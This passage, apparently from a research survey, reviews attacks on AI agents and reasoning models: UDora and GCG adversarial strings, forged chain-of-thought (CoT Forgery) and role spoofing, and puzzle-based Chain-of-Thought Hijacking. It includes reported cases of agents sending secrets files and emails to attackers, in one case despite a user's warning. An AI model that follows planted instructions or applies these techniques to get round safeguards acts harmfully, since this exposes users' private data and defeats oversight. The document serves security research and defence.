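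There is a similar difference in how success on AgentHarm is measured. Its tasks need between two and eight tools, and Andriushchenko and colleagues score how much of the harmful task the agent completes. Zhang and colleagues counted a case as a success if the agent did not refuse and called the target tool. Half of their cases also included a hint about which tool to use first. Without an attack, Ministral succeeded in about 97% of the cases with a hint and 67% of those without one, so the measure partly reflects whether the model could find the right tool. Ministral's overall success rate was already 81.8% without an attack, so UDora added only 18.2 percentage points in raising it to 100%.

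GCG's 99.4% on the same cases is more informative. Zhang and colleagues observed that Ministral tended to call the tool immediately on these tasks, even when instructed to reason first. With no reasoning between the start of the reply and the action, GCG's fixed target worked about as well as UDora's moving one. On WebShop, GCG succeeded against the same model in 52% of cases, and UDora's better mode succeeded in 82%. That pattern fits the explanation that reasoning makes GCG less effective. The comparison is not controlled, however, because the tasks differed, Ministral resisted little on AgentHarm in the first place, and UDora also differs from GCG in how it chooses between candidate strings.

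### Lower rates when the agent's output varies

A model can pick the most likely next token every time, which gives the same output for the same input, or it can draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. Zhang and colleagues used the most likely token when they collected the agent's reasoning. Many deployed agents draw at random, so their reasoning differs from run to run.

Xu, Wang and colleagues reran UDora with random draws in *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood* (2026) and a companion paper, *Pair-Aware Optimization* (2026). The ranges below cover UDora's two modes.

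| UDora's attack success rate (%) | Original study | Reruns with random draws |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, Llama | 81–93 | 44–48 |
| WebShop, Llama | 33–57 | 8–18 |
| AgentHarm, Llama | 87–89 | 61–62 |
| InjecAgent, Ministral | 55–72 | 27–28 |
| WebShop, Ministral | 47–82 | 20–28 |
| AgentHarm, Ministral | 99–100 | 99 |

The AgentHarm figures for Llama come from the first paper only. *Pair-Aware Optimization* reports lower figures, 45% and 51%. However, the results behind the 51% are identical to those the first paper reports for a different attack, which suggests a copying error in one of the papers.

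A likely reason for the fall is that UDora adapts its string to one line of reasoning at a time. If the agent starts differently, the string may no longer fit what the agent writes next. But the reruns also prepared the search differently, and Xu and colleagues had little reason to maximise UDora's performance because they were using it as a baseline for their own new attacks. GCG also fell sharply, from 77% to about 30% on InjecAgent with Llama.

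The reruns also tested REINFORCE-GCG, which, like UDora, drops the fixed opening phrase, but rewards harmful outcomes in general instead of following the agent's particular reasoning. On InjecAgent, it did about as well as UDora on Llama and better on Ministral (38% against 28%). On WebShop, UDora did clearly better on both models. Following the agent's reasoning may therefore help mainly in tasks that require a lot of reasoning, although WebShop's 60 cases are too few to be sure.

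Results also vary by model. On Qwen3-8B, UDora succeeded in only 3% to 5% of InjecAgent cases, no better than GCG.

### The email agent and the need for probabilities

Zhang and colleagues also attacked an email assistant that used Microsoft's AutoGen software and GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model. The assistant had instructions not to reveal private information. It refused when an email asked for the user's last five messages, but when the same email included an optimised string, it fetched the messages and sent their contents to the attacker. In another version of the attack, it disclosed the user's profile information.

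The researchers had no access to GPT-4o's weights, so they could not calculate gradients. Instead, they tried random changes to the string and used the probabilities that OpenAI's service returned with each reply to keep the changes that made the wanted tool call more likely. They report successful examples but no success rate, so the case shows that the attack can work against a closed model, but not how often it does.

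Gradients may matter less to GCG than its name implies. Hofer and colleagues compared the normal version with one that proposed changes at random, and the random version did at least as well on Qwen3-4B (about 33% against 25%). Both versions still needed the model's probabilities to tell which changes had helped. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that services returning only text can undermine their attack.

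Even where the service returns probabilities, a stranger who sends an email doesn't receive those for the victim's assistant, so the attacker would need a close copy of the agent to practise on. UDora is also harder to use on longer tasks. *SEAL* (2026), a study of attacks meant to last through many steps, treats it as a single-step method. To repeat it at every step, an attacker would have to watch the victim's agent at work and optimise a new string each time, which *SEAL* considers unrealistic. Researchers have still built on the method. *OTora* (2026), for example, adapts it to make agents do unnecessary reasoning.

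### Transfer to closed models

An attacker who cannot see a model's output probabilities has to rely on a transfer attack, using strings optimised on an open model. In 2023, Zou and colleagues optimised strings on several open models at once and reached success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% on Claude. They suggested that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

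UDora itself offers little evidence that its strings transfer between models. Zhang and colleagues used strings developed on Llama 3.1 to obtain information about money laundering from Sonar, Perplexity's web search agent. This single example concerned forbidden information, not a harmful action on someone's account.

Hofer and colleagues provide the best recent test of whether strings transfer between models when used against agents, though with GCG strings and not UDora's. They took strings that worked on Qwen3-4B, covering 20 combinations of task and attack, and tried them on seven other models. On larger Qwen models, the success rate was between 22% and 36%. On GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was below 2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was somewhat more vulnerable, at 7.7%, but only to strings optimised over many tasks at once. One Qwen model with 235 billion parameters was vulnerable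 to strings from a model with four billion, so a difference in size alone doesn't explain why the strings failed on other models. Hofer and colleagues think differences in design and training matter more, and note that strings developed on several models at once, as in 2023, might transfer better.

Other recent work found a similar pattern in chatbots. The attack in *TAO-Attack* (2026) succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its success rates were low on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. Many studies still measure transfer on old systems. GPT-3.5 was the only proprietary target in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025), and *SALSA* (November 2026) used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. High transfer rates in such papers are weak evidence about current products. None of these studies tested a closed model released in 2026, so the low rates on GPT-5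 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are the nearest available evidence for such models.

Researchers also only partly understand why strings optimised on one model work on others. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, noted that the field had lacked a rigorous analysis of when and why this transfer happens. Small changes to a model can prevent it. According to *Snare* (2026), strings optimised on a model largely stopped working after light additional training of that model. A company that runs an open model unchanged is more exposed, because an attacker can download the same weights and optimise strings on them directly.

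Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) write in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* that attacks on language models have had limited practical impact despite extensive research, and that existing defences easily detect the incoherent text GCG produces. An attacker who can influence an agent's reasoning with readable language avoids that problem and needs neither gradients nor probabilities.

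## Forged reasoning that a model takes for its own

An attacker can use ordinary language to try to make a model treat outside text as its own earlier reasoning. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested this in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* with passages that imitate the style of a model's chain of thought. They put these passages in user messages and web pages, rather than directly into the agent's thoughts as Nakash and colleagues had done, and the models still often acted on them.

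Some researchers think models take forged reasoning for their own because of role confusion, which means they judge who wrote a text by how it sounds rather than how it is labelled.

### Role labels and the authority they carry

The labels in a model's context give each part a role, and agents built on reasoning models generally use five.

| Role | Text it marks | How the model should treat it |
|---|---|---|
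| System | The developer's standing instructions | Follow them, even where the user asks for something else |
| User | The person's requests | Follow them within the limits set by the developer |
| Reasoning | The model's own chain of thought | Rely on its conclusions |
| Assistant | The model's earlier replies | Treat them as its own statements |
| Tool | Web pages, emails and other results | Use them as information, never as orders |

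Researchers call the ranking of system, user and tool text the instruction hierarchy. Reasoning has a different kind of authority. It isn't an instruction, but it would be of little use if the model had to re-examine every earlier conclusion. Text that passes for the model's own reasoning may therefore escape the scrutiny that the model gives to claims from other sources.

The labels contain special tokens that ordinary text cannot produce, so typing a label's characters into an email yields only ordinary tokens. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) that a model could in principle always identify who wrote a passage by finding the most recent special token and reading the role that follows it. But ordinary training does little to teach this rule. In normal conversations, user messages sound like requests and tool results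 look like data, so a model that infers the role from content is almost always right. It makes mistakes only when text sounds like one role but carries another role's label.

### Results in chats and agents

Ye and colleagues developed their attack, CoT Forgery, in late 2025 for an OpenAI contest to find weaknesses in its models, and they won. In the chat version, a second language model writes a passage in the target's reasoning style, concluding that a harmful request is allowed. The attacker sends the passage and the request to the target in a single message. The attacker needs no access to the target's weights or output probabilities and makes only one attempt.

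In the chat experiment, six OpenAI models received the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark. Forged reasoning raised the attack success rate from 0–4% to above 80% on o4-mini and the two open gpt-oss models, and to 17–52% on the three sizes of GPT-5. The attack also worked on GLM-4.6 (92%), Kimi K2 (84%) and MiniMax-M2 (74%), which come from three Chinese developers.

Ye and colleagues themselves measured the rates for plain requests but took the rates for standard jailbreaks from OpenAI's reports, so the comparison with other jailbreaks is less direct than the comparison with plain requests. The model that wrote the forgeries also judged the replies, counting only those that supplied the requested information.

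The second experiment was closer to the email assistant described earlier. An agent with command-line access and a file of secrets in its workspace had to summarise a web page. Each of 100 Wikipedia pages contained a hidden order to send the file to an outside server. In one version the order appeared alone, and in the other it came with forged reasoning that justified it. The order alone succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. With forged reasoning, the rates rose to between 56% and 70%.

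An attempt counted as a success if the agent tried to send the file, whether or not the upload worked. In a transcript Ye and colleagues published, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page. The agent first noted that uploading secrets was not allowed, then followed the forged conclusion and did it.

The agent experiment cannot show why the forgery worked, because the second version of each page added both a reason for obeying and a style of writing, and either could have persuaded the agent. Ye and colleagues separated the two effects with further tests on the StrongREJECT requests.

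### Style mattered more than argument

The first of these tests replaced the plausible justifications with absurd ones, which made permission depend on things like the colour of the user's shirt. The absurd versions succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for the plausible ones, which suggests that the models weren't weighing the argument.

The second test removed the forgeries' style by having a language model rewrite each one in ordinary prose, with instructions to leave the content unchanged. Average success fell from 61% to 10%, with a sharp drop on every model.

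Rewriting a whole passage changes many things at once, so Ye and colleagues also changed one feature at a time and tested each version on gpt-oss-20b. Turning clipped fragments into normal sentences reduced the attack's success rate from 61% to 26%. Replacing one common two-word phrase reduced it to 42%, while changing the pronouns had little effect (58%). The 61% starting rate is puzzling because the rate for the same model exceeded 80% in the main experiment. The differences between these versions are therefore more informative than the rates.

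The two tests are good evidence that the wording, much more than the quality of the argument, caused the models to comply. They do not show what the wording changed inside the model. A clipped, confident style might have worked because it was forceful, even if the model did not process the passage as its own reasoning.

### How the role probes work

To examine this, Ye and colleagues built role probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes for each token. Training a probe on real conversations would be of little use here. Reasoning in such conversations has both a distinctive label and a distinctive style, so nobody could tell which of the two the probe had learned.

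They therefore started with 250 passages of neutral web text and put a copy of each under all five role labels. They ran the 1,250 resulting sequences through the model and recorded the hidden state of each token in the passages, leaving out the labels themselves. They then trained the probe to predict the label from the hidden state. For a token with hidden state h, the probability that the probe assigns to role r is

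P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ · h + bₖ)

where training sets the weights w and the constant b for each role, and the sum runs over all the roles. The probability for the reasoning role is the token's "CoTness", and the probability for the user role is its "Userness".

All five copies of a passage contain the same words, so the probe can tell them apart only by the label's effect. Ye and colleagues also added random filler so that a passage's position would not reveal its label. They accepted a probe only if it could identify the roles in real conversations, which it had not been trained on.

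They first applied the probe to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. With the correct labels, the model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85%, while the user's messages and the model's replies scored 5% or less. When the researchers removed every label, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they labelled the whole conversation as user text, the reasoning scored 85% for CoTness and 2% for Userness.

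A probe trained only on the effects of labels was thus responding to style. This suggests that labels and style produce overlapping signals inside the model, and that the signal from style is stronger when they conflict. In a broader test, Ye and colleagues relabelled user messages from 200 conversations as tool results. On four open models, average Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, compared with 84% to almost 100% under the correct label. The labels had some effect, but far less than the instruction hierarchy requires.

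Position affected whether a model took text to be in the system role, much as style had for the other roles. On gpt-oss-20b, text near the start of the context registered as system text whatever its label, while a genuine system prompt placed 100 tokens in scored about 5%. This may help explain why models sometimes give a developer's instructions no more weight than a user's.

### Does the internal signal cause the harmful action?

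The forged passages in the StrongREJECT attacks averaged 79% CoTness on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning and 29% for the rewritten versions. When Ye and colleagues grouped all 626 forged and rewritten attempts by CoTness, the attack success rate rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest.

This rise is weaker evidence than it looks. Half the passages had the reasoning style, and the researchers already knew that those succeeded more often than the rest. Pooling the two halves would produce a rise even if CoTness did not predict success within either half.

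The second test of the link was better designed. It used ordinary agent injections, with no forged reasoning, and every attempt contained the same command to send out a file of secrets. Only the surrounding text varied, across 212 versions, many of which stated that the command came from the user, a tool or some other source. Ye and colleagues measured the Userness of the command alone, before gpt-oss-20b had written anything in response. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest.

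Versions that claimed to come from the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. To test whether the probe predicted success beyond the effect of these claims, Ye and colleagues fitted a statistical model that controlled for the declared source. In that model, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for each rise of ten percentage points in Userness.

The researchers chose the wording in both experiments, so the wording caused the differences in success between versions. The evidence that the internal signal causes the action is correlational. Some wordings might raise Userness and separately make the command more noticeable, and the agent might obey only because the command is more noticeable. A direct test would change the internal signal while keeping the text the same. Ye and colleagues rely instead on how well the signal predicts success, and on their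 finding that labels, style and plain declarations all change it in the same way.

Edelman and colleagues found similar evidence without the probes. They asked models to identify the sender of each part of a conversation. The models misidentified the sender of part of a tool result whenever that part was an injection that had fooled them, and never otherwise. This is still a correlation.

The probes need access to a model's hidden states, and Ye and colleagues used them on only four open models, with between 20 and 120 billion parameters. In a later account of the work, they add that reasoning is cleanly separable from other roles less often than user or assistant text is, and that the separation is especially clear in gpt-oss-20b, the model that supplied much of the evidence on CoTness.

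A wrong answer from a probe also does not prove that the model has lost track of the true label, which it may represent in some other way. Attempts to use the probes as detectors have had mixed results. An exploratory version in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) scored between 0.63 and 0.82 on two open models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Edelman and colleagues found the original probes inconsistent, but new ones trained on mock conversations made of random tokens separated clean from spoofed text almost perfectly.

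### Cues other than style

Edelman and colleagues tested newer models and found that they use both content and structure to infer a message's role, although Ye and colleagues sometimes write as if style alone determines it. Content here means the style and sense of a message. Structure means anything that looks like the boundary between two messages, including imitation labels made of ordinary tokens.

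To separate the effects of content and structure, models were asked whether a given snippet came from a tool. Some conversations had misleading content but no false boundaries, while others had random web text inside false boundaries. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever fooled by content but failed on structure. GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by content. A model that resists one kind of imitation may therefore still be vulnerable to the other.

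Combining both cues was very effective. Edelman and colleagues imitated the user rather than the model's reasoning in AgentDojo's simulated office tasks. They compared how often an agent carried out a harmful task when the user asked for it with how often it did so when the request was planted in a tool result.

| Harmful tasks carried out (%) | Asked by the user | Planted in a tool result |
|---|---|---|
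| GPT-5.4 | 49.8 | 47.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6 | 29.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5 | 43.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6 | 61.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9 | 45.2 |

On four of the six models, a planted request was about as effective as a real one. In a simpler test with harmless tasks, the planted request succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%). These figures are for an attacker who can put any characters into a tool result. Some real tools filter or alter such text, which would make the attack harder.

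Training against one kind of imitation gave little protection from the other. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, at first failed completely against both misleading content and false boundaries. After training on misleading content, it resisted new examples of that kind, but its accuracy against false boundaries never rose above 36%. Training on false boundaries did not help it resist misleading content.

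### What OpenAI's retraining achieved

OpenAI found the same weakness independently. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that the company trained against a range of defending models. The attacker started with crude commands to ignore earlier instructions and began forging reasoning only later in training. In one example, it planted a false chain of thought in a search result. The defending agent treated this as its own earlier reasoning and ran a command that sent out simulated user data.

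OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On a test of forged reasoning, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The test covered messages that try to override a higher-ranking instruction, so the figures can't be compared directly with Ye and colleagues' results on StrongREJECT or data theft. The test attacks were new, but they came from the same attacker as the training examples.

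The improvement leaves open whether GPT-5.6 identifies roles more accurately or has learned what forged reasoning tends to look like. *The Illusion of Role Separation* had already asked in 2025 whether training teaches models to tell roles apart or only to memorise known triggers. Ye and colleagues argue that defences built on memorised patterns will keep failing against new wording. OpenAI's results only partly support this view. When Wallace and colleagues kept whole types of task and attack out of training, GPT-5.6 still resisted more than half of the attacks, and as many as 89% on one test. It also resisted every attack in a human-written set, although the writers had targeted older models and could not adapt their attacks to GPT-5.6.

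Ye and colleagues acknowledged in June 2026 that the leading closed models could mostly resist forged reasoning. They think these models do so by relying less on any text that reads like reasoning, including their own. If so, a model's written reasoning would become a less reliable guide to what it does next. They give no figures for this explanation, and the available tests do not show whether it is correct.

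Paying attention to content can also help a model detect forged text. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether models notice when someone has inserted text into their earlier turns. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of insertions that went against its preferences, with no false alarms. The inserted text was labelled as the model's own, so a model that relied only on labels would have missed every insertion.

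OpenAI describes the later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol. That assessment does not include a separate result for forged reasoning.

### How far hiding the reasoning helps

Many developers show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it. Whether this protects the model depends on how the forged text reaches it.

Some attacks need a model that the attacker can run or prompt freely. In *Strong but Brittle*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) tested simple ways to make open reasoning models act as if they had already finished their safety reasoning, or follow reasoning that the attacker supplied. Success rates reached about 90% on five sets of harmful requests. One attack used optimised strings without imitation labels, and it too made models skip their reasoning. Filtering out these labels would therefore not remove the weakness,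 which Chen and colleagues attribute to habits learned in training.

In *BRAINWASHEDLLM*, Poorghaffar Aghdam, Yıldırım and Sav (2026) trained a small model to write harmful reasoning, then inserted that reasoning at the point where larger models begin to reason. On four open models, between 74% and 98% of requests succeeded within five tries, although the attacker saw no output from those models while preparing the attack. The researchers exclude models that hide their reasoning, such as OpenAI's o-series, because an outsider cannot insert text where those models reason.

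Hiding the reasoning protects against that form of attack, but it did not stop CoT Forgery, which puts forged reasoning in a user message or a web page and relies on its style to make the model take it for its own. Ye and colleagues succeeded more than 80% of the time on o4-mini, an o-series model whose full reasoning OpenAI hides.

Hiding a model's reasoning might still help by denying attackers examples of the style to imitate, but Ye and colleagues obtained samples from models with hidden reasoning. They found that several families of models reason in similar styles, so one set of samples was enough for most of their targets. The GPT-5 models resisted better than o4-mini, but hiding can't explain the difference because all of them hide their reasoning. Ye and colleagues point instead to additional safety measures in the GPT-5 series, including automated checks on its reasoning.

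## Long harmless reasoning that weakens refusal

An attacker can also let a model write its own reasoning but fill that reasoning with a harmless task. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models a long, harmless puzzle to solve before a harmful request. Models trained to refuse such requests almost always complied.

They attribute its success to refusal dilution, in which a model's internal refusal signal weakens as harmless reasoning fills its context. If they are right, the problem goes beyond puzzles, because agents often do long stretches of harmless work before a risky step. The explanation conflicts with evidence that models become safer when they reason for longer.

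### A puzzle before the request

The attack is a black-box jailbreak. A second language model writes a puzzle, such as a Sudoku or a logic grid, and adds the harmful request to the end. The target model often reasons for more than five minutes before answering the request.

Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on 100 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests for comparing attacks and defences. They also ran Mousetrap, H-CoT and AutoRAN, three earlier attacks on reasoning models.

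| Attack success rate (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | Grok 3 Mini | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mousetrap | 44 | 25 | 60 | 22 |
| H-CoT | 60 | 65 | 66 | 11 |
| AutoRAN | 69 | 47 | 61 | 5 |
| Chain-of-Thought Hijacking | 99 | 94 | 100 | 94 |

The attack also reached 100% on four models from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek-R1.

These rates probably overstate what a single attempt would achieve, because the method can try again after a refusal. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the answers, but it was also one of the targets and the model that Zhao and colleagues suggest for writing the puzzles. They acknowledge that automated judges can count too many or too few refusals. However, the rival attacks were judged by the same standard, so judging errors are unlikely to account for a gap as wide as the one on Claude 4 Sonnet. The targets are all 2025 models, and Zhao and colleagues gave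 the models' developers details of the attack before publishing it, so later models may resist it better.

The idea for the attack came from a pilot experiment that varied reasoning length without using a puzzle. The researchers gave 100 HarmBench requests to s1-32B, an open reasoning model. It complied with 27% of them when they cut its reasoning down to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned as usual, and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason longer.

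The pilot is the study's most direct evidence that longer reasoning itself weakens refusal. However, the prompt in the longest condition also urged the model to work through the request step by step, which may have pushed it towards answering. s1-32B already complied with half of the harmful requests when it reasoned normally, so the result may not carry over to models that refuse more firmly.

### How researchers measure the refusal signal

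To test their explanation, Zhao and colleagues needed a way to measure how strongly a model leans towards refusing. They built on work from 2024 by Andy Arditi and colleagues, who had found that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single pattern in the model's hidden states, known as the refusal direction. To find it, researchers average the hidden states for many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

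r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

They then scale r to a length of 1, which gives a vector v. For a token with hidden state h, the strength of the refusal signal is the projection of h onto v:

R = h · v

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers and v were (0.6, 0.8). A hidden state of (5, 10) would give R = 3 + 8 = 11, while (5, 0) would give R = 3. The first state lies further along the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

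Refusal in Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model, depends heavily on this direction. When Zhao and colleagues removed it from the model's hidden states, compliance with harmful requests rose from 11% to 91%. When they added it while the model handled harmless requests, compliance fell from 94% to 1%. Both interventions require access to the model's internals, whereas the puzzle attack would have to weaken the signal along this direction through text alone.

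### What happens to the signal as reasoning grows

The researchers next recorded 47,000 tokens of Qwen3-14B's reasoning about a puzzle. They cut material from the middle to make shorter versions, the shortest with 1,000 tokens. They followed the same puzzle with a harmless request, a harmful one, or a harmful one wrapped in a simple, well-known jailbreak, and measured R at the end of each version of the reasoning.

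R fell as the reasoning grew longer for both kinds of harmful request, most strongly in the model's later layers. It barely changed for harmless requests, so longer reasoning did not lower R for every input. Another open model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a weaker version of this pattern between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens.

However, these measurements were taken before the model had reasoned about the request itself. Even if the signal was weak then, the model could still recognise the harm a moment later. The experiment also measured only the signal at each length, not how often the model complied.

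Zhao and colleagues then looked for the cause in the model's attention heads, the components that determine how much it draws on each earlier token. They compared the attention paid to the harmful request, H, with the attention paid to the wording of the puzzle, P:

attention ratio = Σ(t in H) αₜ / Σ(t in P) αₜ

where αₜ is the attention on token t. The ratio fell from 0.190 to 0.158 as the reasoning grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, a drop of about 17%. The request and the puzzle kept the same wording throughout, so a change in their lengths can't explain the drop.

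But the formula leaves out the model's reasoning, so it shows only that the request loses attention relative to the puzzle's wording. Attention maps from ten successful attacks are more relevant, because they show that most of the model's attention was on its own harmless reasoning as it began its harmful answer.

In a final experiment, the researchers disabled the heads whose attention ratio fell most clearly with length. This weakened the refusal signal more than disabling the same number of random heads, so the selected heads evidently support that signal. (The researchers give the number of heads as 60 in the text and 6 in the figures.) But the experiment did not measure the model's answers, and it does not establish that a long puzzle has the same effect as disabling the heads. A stronger test would restore the signal during a long puzzle and see whether the model refused again.

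*AI reasoning models that can ‘think’ are more vulnerable to jailbreak attacks* (Nolan, 2025) reported promising early tests of a defence that monitors this signal during reasoning. The revised paper suggests such monitoring but reports no tests of it.

### Length or disguise

The puzzle lengthens the model's reasoning, but it also disguises the request. In a published example, the request is worded in the puzzle's terms, so that a harmful answer looks like part of the solution. A model might comply because it fails to detect that the request is harmful, even if it has reasoned only briefly. In an earlier summary, Zhao and colleagues also attribute part of the attack's success to its cue for a final answer.

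A test on GPT-5-mini gives some support to the idea that the attack works through disguise. Zhao and colleagues tried the attack on 50 requests at each of three reasoning-effort settings. It succeeded on 36 requests (72%) at minimal effort, 38 (76%) at low effort and 34 (68%) at high effort, differences that could easily be due to chance. If the attack depended on long reasoning, it should have done much worse at minimal effort.

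Zhao and colleagues point out that the effort setting is not the same as the length of the reasoning. A hard puzzle may lead to long reasoning at any setting. The model can also work through the puzzle in its visible answer, which would fill the context in much the same way. The test therefore doesn't rule out dilution, but it does support their more modest conclusion that turning up the effort is not a reliable defence.

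Other researchers have controlled the length of reasoning without adding a puzzle. Wu and colleagues cut the reasoning off at a limit or prompted the model to keep going, and refusal of harmful requests hardly changed. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* found that making four open models reason past their natural stopping point did not change how early they settled on refusing or complying. Both results are evidence against a general rule that longer reasoning weakens refusal. In these tests, however, the models were reasoning about the request itself, so long reasoning about something unrelated might still weaken refusal.

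*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* also suggests a way to tell the two explanations apart. The researchers trained a classifier on the model's hidden state at the first token of its reasoning. The classifier's predictions of whether the model would eventually refuse scored between 0.84 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers cut the reasoning off after its first fifth and generated several endings, the endings rarely differed in whether the model refused. If the same classifier were applied to the puzzle attack and predicted compliance before the model had started on the puzzle, that would point to disguise. Dilution would be more likely if it predicted a refusal that never came.

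The most informative experiment would compare a disguised request in a short puzzle with a plain request after a long puzzle. *Reasoning Hijacking* (2026) controls for length, but in a different attack, which plants false criteria in text that a model has to classify as spam or not. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with the false criteria. With irrelevant text in their place, the rate stayed around 30%, even when the researchers doubled the length to 402 tokens. Content mattered more than length there, but 402 tokens is very little compared with the reasoning a puzzle can produce, and the padding was part of the input, not the model's own reasoning.

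### Why the subject of the reasoning matters

*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier et al., 2026) found that a reasoning model's refusal depends on both what it writes and its internal refusal signal. The researchers pushed the hidden states of an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 away from the refusal direction on 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused.

| Hidden states | Reasoning | Compliance (%) |
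|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Original | 0 |
| Pushed away from refusal | Original | 39 |
| Pushed away from refusal | None | 70 |
| Pushed away from refusal | Newly written under the push | 94 |
| Unchanged | Copied from the pushed runs | 48 |

The original reasoning protected the model, since compliance was much higher without it. New reasoning written under the push increased compliance, and about half of that effect remained after the push ended. Yang and colleagues tested only one small model and did not test which parts of the reasoning made the difference.

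Their results suggest a variation on refusal dilution. When a model reasons about a harmful request, it may write down grounds for refusing and then build on them. Reasoning about a puzzle adds no such grounds, so the model has less to support a refusal when it reaches the request. On this account, the puzzle weakens refusal mainly by taking up reasoning that the model might otherwise have spent on the request, and the puzzle's length matters less.

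### The evidence that more reasoning makes models safer

Zhao and colleagues present their findings as a challenge to the view that longer reasoning improves safety. They cite OpenAI's work on deliberative alignment, a method introduced in December 2024 that trains models to reason about written safety rules before they answer. Long reasoning about a Sudoku does not test this method directly, because the method depends on the model reasoning about the rules.

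The main experimental evidence for the opposing view comes from a January 2025 OpenAI study of o1-preview and o1-mini by Zaremba and colleagues. As described earlier, more reasoning nearly eliminated successful attacks from instructions planted in web pages. The researchers also combined 60 forbidden requests with 35 known jailbreaks and scored the worst tenth of the answers to each request. By this measure, the models became safer almost steadily as they reasoned more. In a separate test, the researchers reused attacks that human testers had developed at other levels of reasoning. These worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

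Zaremba and colleagues caution that these results have limits. They argue that a model can respond safely only if it can tell the parts of its context apart, clear rules exist, and it knows those rules and applies them to the case at hand. Their work shows that reasoning helps with the last of these conditions. Reasoning gave little protection against the reworded requests mentioned earlier, and a puzzle that disguises a request may work because of the same weakness.

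They also anticipated something close to Chain-of-Thought Hijacking. Their automated attacker sometimes distracted the model with unrelated work, which could make the model use an unusually large amount of reasoning. So the two studies conflict less than they seem to. More reasoning tended to help when the model used it to check what it was being asked to do, but an attacker could still divert that reasoning to something else.

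*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested models on requests whose harmful purpose they had to infer by combining information scattered through a long text. Higher reasoning effort improved safety at every text length, although the gains became smaller. The researchers suggest that piecing together the purpose and recognising it as harmful may draw on the same limited amount of reasoning. If so, a hard puzzle could draw on it too.

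### Tests on agents in 2026

Most recent tests on agents use planted instructions rather than puzzles, and their results differ by model. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) compared Qwen-Flash, an Alibaba model, with reasoning off and on. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained an attacking model against GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, then tested the attack at different levels of reasoning effort. The first four rows below cover planted instructions written in ordinary language.

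| Attack success rate (%) | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Flash, office tasks | 12 | 16 |
| Qwen-Flash, travel | 27 | 44 |
| Qwen-Flash, workplace chat | 47 | 71 |
| Qwen-Flash, banking | 33 | 66 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra, workplace chat | 63 | 51 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra, mixed tasks from AgentDyn | 19 | 18 |

The attacks differ, so the table can't be used to rank the two models, but it does show that reasoning changed their results in opposite directions. For Qwen-Flash, the researchers suggest that reasoning made the agent better at carrying out the planted task but not at spotting the attack. For GPT-5.6-Terra, more reasoning effort helped overall, though the improvement on AgentDyn was less than two percentage points. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 to resist planted instructions, so this pattern fits the hypothesis in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that extra reasoning helps most when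 a model is already robust, but two models are far too few to confirm it.

The source of the hostile text also matters. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on food delivery, shopping and travel booking, with reasoning off and on. When the attacker altered the agent's system prompt, reasoning made every agent more vulnerable in all three settings, by up to 42 percentage points. Reasoning also made most agents more vulnerable to false results from their own tools. Zheng and colleagues think agents trust these sources and use reasoning to justify what they are told.

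With less trusted sources, the effect of reasoning depended on the agent. Reasoning made attacks through user requests 2 to 16 points less successful on Kimi K2 but 14 to 30 points more successful on Qwen-Plus. It improved Claude Haiku 4.5's resistance to forged memories by 8 points in each setting. Each comparison used about 50 tasks, so a change of a few points could be due to chance.

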